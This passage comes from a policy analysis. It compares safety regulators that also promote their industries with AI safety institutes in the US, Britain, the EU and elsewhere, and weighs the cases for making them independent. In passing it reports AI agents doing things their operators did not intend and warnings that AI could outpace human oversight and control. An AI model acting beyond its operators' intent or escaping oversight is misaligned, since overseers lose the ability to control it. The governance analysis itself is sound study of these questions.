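Their method, an event study, uses share prices to estimate how much a piece of news changed what investors thought a company was worth. The researcher first works out how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculates

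abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a shipping company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of the news the market rises by 1 per cent, so its shares should rise by 1.2 per cent. If they fall by 0.8 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −2 per cent.

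One company's shares can move that much for no clear reason, so researchers average over many companies. If unexplained daily movements are typically about 2 per cent, the average for 25 unrelated companies would typically differ from zero by only 0.4 per cent, and an average fall of 2 per cent would be hard to explain by chance. But news about freight rates can move all shipping companies' shares together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

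Marín Uribe and Sicotte found strong evidence that investors thought the split would hurt ocean carriers. They take this as support for Laffont and Martimort's theory that a company finds it harder to capture several regulators than one. If the old agency had been doing valuable favours for the carriers, the carriers' shares should fall by roughly the value of the favours investors expected them to lose.

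Share prices could also have fallen because investors expected two agencies to mean more paperwork, or expected the new officials to be stricter for reasons unrelated to the split. The study also found some evidence that industries with net exports gained, which partly answers the paperwork explanation. Exporters pay the carriers to move their goods, so if they gained, investors probably expected money to pass from carriers to their customers rather than be spent on duplicated administration. The evidence that exporters gained was weaker than the evidence that carriers lost.

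The study measures investors' expectations, which may have been wrong about what the new agencies would do. It is also more informative about freight charges than about safety, which in American shipping is mainly the Coast Guard's job. Still, it is unusual in examining a real split, and its result matches what capture theory would predict.

An event study of a safety split would be harder to do. The government announced the breakup of the MMS while oil was still pouring into the Gulf, so much bigger news was moving oil companies' shares. It announced the 2026 merger alongside staff cuts, so a rise in drilling companies' shares could mean that investors expected weaker inspections, faster leasing or just less paperwork.

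### Independence and competition authorities

Competition authorities, which investigate cartels and review mergers, offer a better test of independence because many countries have one and they do similar work. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Hanretty and Koop (2017) compared authorities in 30 OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, from 2005 to 2014. Their index of formal independence covers legal rules that make it harder for politicians to influence decisions in advance, such as how long an authority's head serves and whether a minister can dismiss him or her.

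The measure of quality was the yearly star rating given by a trade publication, the *Global Competition Review*. It surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its editors then adjust the ratings using interviews and statistics. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of receiving at least four stars out of five. Raising its formal independence to the level of the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40 per cent. The estimated benefit was larger than that of hiring 100 more staff, which would have more than doubled the authority's size in half the observations.

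Requirements to report to politicians did not improve the ratings and may have lowered them. Hanretty and Koop point out that these were mostly routine duties, such as submitting annual plans and accounts, so other forms of accountability might work better.

The study also tested whether authorities did better when more of their staff worked on competition instead of other duties, such as consumer protection, and found no significant benefit. This is the study's closest test of whether combining jobs does harm, but it is a mild one, because protecting consumers conflicts with competition policy far less than selling oil leases conflicts with safety.

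Formal independence was a poor guide to some authorities' ratings. Germany's authority had one of the lower independence scores, but its rating rose from four stars to five. Mexico's had the highest independence score after a reform in 2013, but its rating stayed at three stars. German politicians may leave their authority alone even without a law requiring it. The ratings also have a weakness, because lawyers who believe in independent regulators may be inclined to rate them higher.

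Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, used economic data instead of expert opinion to study competition authorities in 27 European Union countries from 1993 to 2009. If independent authorities enforce competition law more reliably, foreign companies should be more willing to invest and consumer prices should be lower. Guidi found no significant effect of formal independence on either. The study scored countries without an independent authority as having zero independence, so the result also casts doubt on the benefit of creating one.

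The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because better investigations can impress lawyers without visibly changing a country's inflation rate, which depends on energy prices, interest rates and much else. Guidi makes a similar point about prices. Nothing else in the models explained foreign investment convincingly either, which suggests that it was a poor measure of what a competition authority does. Anyone judging a safety regulator has the same choice between expert opinion, which may be biased, and outcomes that the regulator only partly controls.

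### Can competition policy teach us about safety?

Hanretty and Koop think their conclusions apply to other regulators, and part of their reasoning does. Politicians may want to go easy on a national company before an election, and they may want an oil field to keep producing for the same reason. An official they can't easily dismiss is better able to refuse.

But they also point out that a competition authority oversees the whole economy, while most other regulators oversee a single industry, which has a much better chance of capturing them. A law that protects a nuclear regulator from ministers does not protect it from the companies that train its future staff and supply its data.

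Competition authorities and safety regulators also need different kinds of expertise. A competition authority can hire economists who have never worked for the company under investigation, whereas the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers to understand Boeing's software. Courts regularly test competition decisions, so an authority can learn from its mistakes within a few years, while a safety regulator may repeat a mistake for decades before an accident exposes it.

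Hanretty and Koop left out authorities that were part of a ministry, because they could not place them on the same scale of independence. Their findings about greater independence therefore apply only to authorities already outside a ministry, and can't show what happens when an authority leaves one, as Britain's offshore inspectors and Japan's nuclear regulators did.

### Governments do not choose at random

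Governments choose which agencies get several jobs, and their reasons may also affect how well those agencies perform. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers decide at random who receives a drug, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

This selection problem could explain all of the gap Carrigan found. Suppose an agency's structure has no effect on its score, and agencies score 45 in fields that are hard to manage and 60 in easy ones. If four-fifths of mixed agencies but only one-fifth of the others work in hard fields, the mixed agencies will average 48 and the others 57. Those are almost exactly the averages Carrigan found, even though splitting an agency would not improve its score. His comparisons within departments reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Interior Department, for instance, contains both the Bureau of Land Management, which has to settle conflicts over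 grazing and drilling, and the Geological Survey, which mostly does research.

Governments also tend to split agencies that have just failed. Carrigan argues that this makes his estimate too low, because the remaining mixed agencies look better once the worst are gone. He is right about this effect, but his argument doesn't address the possibility that governments give several jobs to agencies in difficult fields to begin with. In a study that followed agencies over time, splits after failures would cause the opposite error, as they do in accident counts that start with a disaster.

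Researchers also have to decide which agencies count as separate. After 2011 a data set would probably have listed BOEM and BSEE as two agencies, although they shared an office and a computer system. If many separations are as incomplete as that one, a study could find no benefit even if thorough separation works well.

No study appears to have compared accidents, or warning signs of them, across many safety regulators with different degrees of separation. Nuclear power would be a natural place to try, since about 30 countries have reactors and unplanned shutdowns are a common indicator. But the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an "effective separation" between regulators and promoters, so most governments claim to have it. A researcher would need to know how the regulators behave in practice, for example how often each has kept a reactor closed when the energy ministry wanted it running.

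## Which AI safety institutes sit in ministries that promote AI?

Governments have put most of the best-known AI safety institutes inside ministries that also promote AI. Britain moved its institute out of such a ministry in July 2026, but only into the department that now runs the government's AI strategy. Most of these bodies don't have a dual mandate in the strict sense, because they test AI models but don't regulate anyone. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can fine AI companies and also helps the industry grow.

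An institute without legal powers is easy to weaken without overruling a safety decision. A company can decline to hand over a model, and a minister can keep a report private. Access to models and control over publication therefore matter as much as which ministry the institute sits in.

### The United States

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST is mainly a measurement laboratory, but its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. The Commerce Department also runs a programme to help American companies export AI.

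The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions with other countries' institutes.

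NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on the most capable models. The centre's staff test whether models could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological agents. They also compare American AI with foreign AI and measure "foreign political bias" in models.

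Testers need to talk to companies, so being industry's contact point is not in itself promotional. The interest in international competition is closer to promotion, because it gives the centre a reason to dwell on the faults of foreign models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Two examples don't establish a bias, and DeepSeek's models may have deserved the criticism.

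CAISI gets models to test through agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

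The agreements provide good access for a body that has no power to demand it. But NIST describes them as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty on a company to fix a fault or delay a release.

Six months later the centre was in a poor state. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking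 why.

NIST's head is now also CAISI's acting director, so a dispute between testing and promotion doesn't have to go above the centre's director to reach someone responsible for both. By that measure, the centre is less separate from promotion than the US offshore safety bureau was before the 2026 merger.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence is thin, because both sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions. The timing suggests that the reported arrangement did not cause the centre's silence, which Congress had noticed months earlier. If the account is right,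 though, the formal chain from CAISI through NIST to the commerce secretary no longer shows who decides what the centre may publish.

### The unpublished testing framework

The American government has also kept its framework for testing new models private. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. In November 2026, The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" reported that officials were still withholding it. Outsiders therefore can't check what companies are asked to do, what part CAISSI plays, or what happens if a model does badly.

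The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but other parts of the government have shown they can block a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", calls the result a licensing system in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

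CAISSI cannot stop a release, but the ministry above it can. That ministry also wants American AI to sell abroad, which would usually make it reluctant to stop one. The June episode shows that it will sometimes act anyway, though export controls are a clumsy way to regulate safety. CAISSI's tests could matter a great deal if officials rely on them for such decisions, but it is hard to tell whether they do because the framework is unpublished.

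### Whom does the British institute answer to?

On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. AISI's website still describes it as part of the old department. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI also moved to the Cabinet Office, while much of the old department's support for science and new companies went to an enlarged business department.

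AISI now appears to answer to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and through the Cabinet Office to the prime minister. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office to Parliament about AI regulation. A parliamentary committee's letter that month, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), lists Narayan as holding posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

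The move put AISI in a different department from most of the officials who support AI companies, but the same minister covers both departments. The government also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive its overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". The separation is weak, but probably no weaker than before, since the science secretary had also been responsible for both AISI and the growth of the AI industry.

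The overlap extends to individual advisers. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the announcement, Narayan credited Leung with building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres. An adviser with both jobs can take a safety warning straight to the prime minister, but may also trade safety against growth before any minister hears the argument.

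### A name change and an unkept promise

Ministers have set the British institute's priorities directly. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also instructed it to test models from any source and set up a new team within it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

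The change narrowed what the institute studies but didn't obviously make it more lenient toward AI companies. Kyle still wanted it to study whether AI systems might cause harm themselves, as well as how people misuse them. But if a minister can remove one subject from the institute's work by letter, a minister could remove others the same way.

Kyle had earlier told a Financial Times conference, in November 2024, that the government would legislate to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Two years later, Parliament has not passed such a law.

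*Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praised AISI's research but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or stop their deployment.

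In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover and a legal right to enter them. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no comparable right to enter AI companies.

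The government has begun to consider new laws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Such reports could become a precursor indicator for AI, like those the American offshore regulator tried and failed to obtain before 2010. The reports alone would not give AISI the right to test a model.

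### Seventeen days without new models

AISI depends on the American government as well as on American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

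The White House dropped the request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, and on the same day the British government confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

A British law might not have prevented this short interruption. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but an American company facing contradictory demands from the two governments might obey its own government or delay the British release. Moving AISI to another British department would have made even less difference.

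In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI should prepare for the possibility that it might lose early access. They suggest, among other things, that it help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test and certify AI systems for others. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could supply free testing software and help set the standards that companies must meet to win government contracts.

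They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. It would also give AISI a promotional function of its own for the first time, though it would promote the companies that check AI, not those that build it. The conflict would be milder than the AEC's, since assurance companies gain when customers demand more testing. But AISI might find it awkward to announce that a test sold by British companies doesn't work.

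### The letter of 29 November

AISI has continued to publish research, including studies of how AI systems persuade people and how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up with the best closed ones. Its most striking recent publication is a letter to the prime minister, signed by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and dated 29 November 2026. The prime minister's office published it the next day.

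According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They believe, with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

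Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. In it, the prime minister sets out four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification of their safety work, and directing AI towards good uses. Independent verification might mean placing outside experts inside the companies. Burnham did not tell the committee that AISI would get powers to do any of this.

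The letter shows that an institute close to ministers can issue a blunt public warning, at least when ministers want to hear it. Burnham had already put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the letter helped him argue for that priority. A harder test would be a finding that threatened something the government wanted, such as a data centre deal with the company whose model had failed. The prime minister's office also chose when to release the letter, so its publication is little evidence of what AISI could publish over a minister's objection.

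The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that the wider government still leans towards growth. The committee credits the government with reducing some risks, particularly to national security, but complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

### The EU's AI Office

Of these bodies, the EU's AI Office most resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission. It is part of the European Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, whose job includes strengthening Europe's digital industry. The office itself has units for AI safety and enforcing the rules, and others that support research and innovation and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

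Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office has legal enforcement powers. The AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and the Commission does this through the AI Office. Officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. They can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

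The AI Office handles both promotion and regulation but keeps them in separate units, much as the AEC did after 1961. Disputes between the units go to the head of the office, then to a director-general and a commissioner, who are also responsible for both functions. The Commission decides on fines and controls what the office publishes, within the act's rules protecting trade secrets.

The leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, so European officials who want to help their own industry may have less reason than the AEC had to go easy on the companies they supervise most closely. They might instead be too strict with foreign companies and too lenient with a European one. The office has had its full powers for only four months, which is too little time to tell.

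### Institutes in five other countries

Other governments have made similar choices. The table describes the arrangements under which they set up their institutes.

| Country | Institute and parent body | Parent's promotional work | Powers and access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the industry ministry, METI | Industry generally, including digital technology | No power to compel; companies cooperate voluntarily | The institute issues its own testing guides |
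| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute under the science ministry | AI research and the AI industry | None of its own, but the minister can investigate and fine companies | The institute, under the ministry |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research partners under the electronics and IT ministry | Computing power, Indian models and start-ups | No power to compel | The ministry's AI programme and its partners |
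| Singapore | A university research centre with government funding | The digital economy, through the state body that helps to fund the centre | No power to compel | Mainly university researchers |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the innovation and economic development ministry | Business growth and investment in AI | No power to compel | The ministry and the researchers it funds |

All of these except India belong to an international network of ten members that compares methods of testing AI, according to NIST's list.

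Japan's decision to put its institute under METI stands out because the same ministry housed the nuclear regulator until after Fukushima. The parallel is limited, since the nuclear regulator decided whether reactors could run, while the AI institute has nothing to license. Singapore's institute may be freer than most in what it publishes because academics do the research, though those who depend on government grants may still be cautious.

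Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest towards making one authority responsible for both promoting AI and regulating its safety. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, covers both the development of AI and public trust in it. The law requires the science minister to support the industry and empowers the minister to enforce safety rules. South Korea's AI safety institute only advises and tests, so the conflict of interest lies mostly with the minister, who receives its results.

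## How far do these lessons apply to AI safety institutes?

A minister responsible for an AI safety institute faces much the same temptations as the ministers who were once responsible for oil and nuclear inspectors. But unlike those inspectorates, most of the institutes can't refuse a permit or shut anything down.

### Where the comparison holds

Voters and colleagues will judge an AI minister largely on growth. Narayan (2026) told Parliament about a summer of incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend. The statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, began with economic growth and the government's determination that Britain should "seize that opportunity". A minister can sincerely want both growth and safety, but growth is easier to see, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies here too.

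Expertise is also concentrated in the companies, as it was at Boeing. In the United States, people with new doctorates who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The same few people also move between government and industry. In a September 2026 letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned the position of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. ARIA doesn't test AI models, but an institute that recruits from the same small group will face similar conflicts wherever it sits in government.

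The third similarity is strategic rivalry. Rivalry hurried the building of America's first civilian reactors, and officials now worry about competition from China in AI. The national laboratory proposal presents better testing as a way to increase American AI exports and counter foreign competition. This makes commercial sense because foreign customers should prefer tested models, but it also gives the testers' sponsor a reason to want favorable results for American models.

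### Where the comparison fails

A lenient drilling inspector could approve a faulty valve, but an AI institute makes no equivalent decision, so it can do harm only by staying silent or by wrongly reassuring people. Moving it to another ministry would not give it power over a company that ignored its findings. After alarming reports about AI systems in September, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

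Another difference is that AI institutes rely on voluntary access. Britain's offshore inspectors kept their legal right to board platforms when they changed ministries, whereas an AI institute that moved would keep only its agreements with companies, which might be less willing to cooperate with its new parent body. AI developers can also avoid a country more easily than oil companies can, because oil fields cannot be moved. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The higher EU figure is consistent with its stricter rules, but the gap is small and other laws could explain part of it.

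AI risks are also harder to count than gas leaks. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Institutes can measure some AI abilities quite well. In May, Britain's AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But the harm a model causes also depends on who uses it and whether its safeguards work. Until someone counts AI incidents consistently, nobody could judge a reorganised institute by its safety record.

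Governments also want to use AI themselves. Britain's employment ministry had no particular use for North Sea oil, which helped make it a suitable home for offshore inspectors, but almost any ministry could use AI. Health and welfare departments hope it will save money, and security agencies want it for defence and perhaps for attack. The nearest parallel is the old Atomic Energy Commission, which built weapons as well as promoting reactors. A government may therefore be unable to find a neutral ministry to house its institute.

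### The case for moving the institutes out

A British minister has already narrowed AISI's work by letter, and the American government has fired a head of its counterpart, CAISI. Neither had to overrule a safety finding to do so. A minister who disliked a finding could use the same methods, and staff who know this may soften their reports without being asked. A body with its own statute would be harder to redirect. Outsiders could also learn more from its silence, because they would have less reason to suspect that a minister was behind it.

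Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to have a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards on the most advanced models. Its plan would have left the regulator under the science department, which was then also responsible for the growth of the AI industry. That is closer to the American offshore arrangement of 2011 than to a separate ministry, although a statute would have made it more durable.

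The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent and at arm's length from ministers, but argues against making it a regulator. This would protect AISI's findings without giving companies a new reason to hide things from it, but it would also leave AISI unable to act on what it found.

Some evidence from other fields supports independence. Hanretty and Koop found that experts gave better ratings to competition authorities with more legal protection from politicians. But those authorities can investigate unwilling companies, a power most AI institutes lack.

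One objection to an independent institute is that voters can't remove it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much stronger laws on AI, but it still thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. One response is to make only the institute's findings independent. The institute would be free to call a model dangerous, and a minister would decide what to do about it and answer for the result.

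In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder to protect commissioners from dismissal. Congress might have more freedom to protect the leaders of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, because such a body exercises less executive power than one that licenses models. A court would have to settle that.

### The case for keeping them inside

AISI has done well inside government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain's access to unreleased models was "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Narayan had earlier told MPs the government would build its own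 expertise through AISI, help a wider industry of AI testers to grow, and regulate AI "at the point of use", for example in a hospital or a bank.

Companies may be more open with AISI because it can't fine them. The FAA's leaders made a similar argument about airlines. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is some evidence against the view that companies want weak testers, though a company might support a voluntary tester in the hope of avoiding a strict regulator.

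An institute inside government can also get a minister's attention quickly. When AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November, he read their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to a transcript published by Byrne, who questioned him at that hearing, Burnham said that AI companies, including Anthropic, had also told the government they were worried. An independent commission could have sent the same letter but might have waited longer for a reply. But Walter Cruickshank recalled that when the US offshore safety bureau became separate, its head gained a regular place in meetings with political leaders.

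Pay is a weaker argument for keeping an institute inside a ministry, at least in America, where ordinary federal hiring rules apply to CAISSI. Under the national laboratory proposal, the Commerce Department would avoid those rules by sponsoring a federally funded research and development centre, which is a laboratory that the government finances and an outside organisation runs. The centre could recruit from the same pool as the companies. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISSI's $10 million. A full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, the proposal's example, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

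Such a laboratory would have some independence. The proposal cites experts who think a sponsor should set a laboratory's objectives and let it choose its methods. But the laboratory would also supply technical expertise for export promotion, which a pure testing body doesn't do.

CAISSI stopped publishing despite being inside a ministry, and British ministers could not prevent AISI from losing early access to new American models for 17 days. Ministers' support is valuable, but an institute that depends on it has little to fall back on when a minister loses interest or leaves.

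### The case for putting independence elsewhere

A third group would leave the institutes where they are and make the testing industry independent. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that AI companies either test their own models or choose who tests them. They doubt that an ordinary agency can solve this problem. They argue that *Slaughter* has made agencies less independent, and that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, has reduced the weight given to agencies' expertise.

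One proposal would create a federal clearinghouse to set minimum standards for AI auditors and accredit those that met them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the audits. The clearinghouse would assign the auditor for each audit, so that the company could not pick a lenient one. Auditors would have much less reason to fear losing business if they reported problems. The FAA's 2005 rule did nearly the opposite by letting aircraft makers choose their own checkers.

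Laffont and Martimort's model gives the idea some theoretical support, because a company would have to keep several auditors quiet instead of one institute.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* shares this aim and suggests a pooled fund with rules on who counts as an independent assessor. An EU code of practice already asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

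The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, deals with a different conflict of interest. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models need government assessment and decides which models meet it. Liu wants those assessments checked by existing federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, so the checks would improve the evidence they use without limiting their power.

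The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies could stay out, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer, although customers and insurers might come to distrust those that refused. Auditors would also still depend on companies for information. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but a private auditor can evidently lose control of its findings too.

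The clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a president might try to influence it. But changing the rules for accrediting auditors is slow and fairly visible, so it would be a clumsy way to suppress a finding about a particular model.

### What legislators have proposed

American bills would do more to preserve CAISI than to make it independent. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would establish the centre by law within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by order. But the centre would rely on public information and whatever companies chose to provide, and its mission would be to help develop voluntary best practices. The last of its listed tasks is to find techniques and metrics "to promote the development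 of artificial intelligence". Congress would therefore write a promotional function into the centre's statute, as it did for the FAA in 1958.

In June, the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had also drafted a much larger bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

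Regular compulsory audits would be a big step beyond voluntary testing. The three-year freeze on state laws is harder to defend on safety grounds, because states could not make up for a weak federal system while it lasted. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that three senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill in September.

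The British government once promised to give AISI a statutory basis, though mainly to strengthen its voluntary work with companies, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 it instead proposed giving powers to ministers, tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refused. Smith explains that it could reach a foreign developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model, and objects to the breadth of the powers and the short time Parliament had to examine them.

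The clause would help with access, which a change of ministry cannot do. But ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain would decide when to use it. The government is also planning a bill on "regulating for growth", and a minister told the House of Lords in June that regulation and growth are "not a trade-off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is often true, since people avoid products they don't trust, but the two conflict most when a company is about to release a model that testers think is dangerous.

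### A dangerous model, one week before release

Suppose an institute is testing an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. Seven days before the planned release, its staff find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems and that users can defeat its safeguards in an afternoon. The company disputes the finding and wants to release the model on time, and the institute, like most real ones, has no power to stop it.

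| Arrangement | Who can delay publication? | Who can cut the budget? | Who can dismiss the head? | Who can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the promoting ministry | The minister for AI growth | The same minister | The same minister | That minister, but only by using some other law |
| Double reporting | Either minister, if both must approve | Probably the ministry that handles the institute's administration | Probably the same ministry | Either minister, but only by using some other law |
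| Separate ministry | The safety minister, or the cabinet | The safety minister and the treasury | The safety minister | The safety minister, but only by using some other law |
| Independent commission | The commissioners, or a court if the company sues | The legislature, usually for the next year | The president or a minister, but only for good cause where courts uphold that limit | The commission, if its statute allows it |

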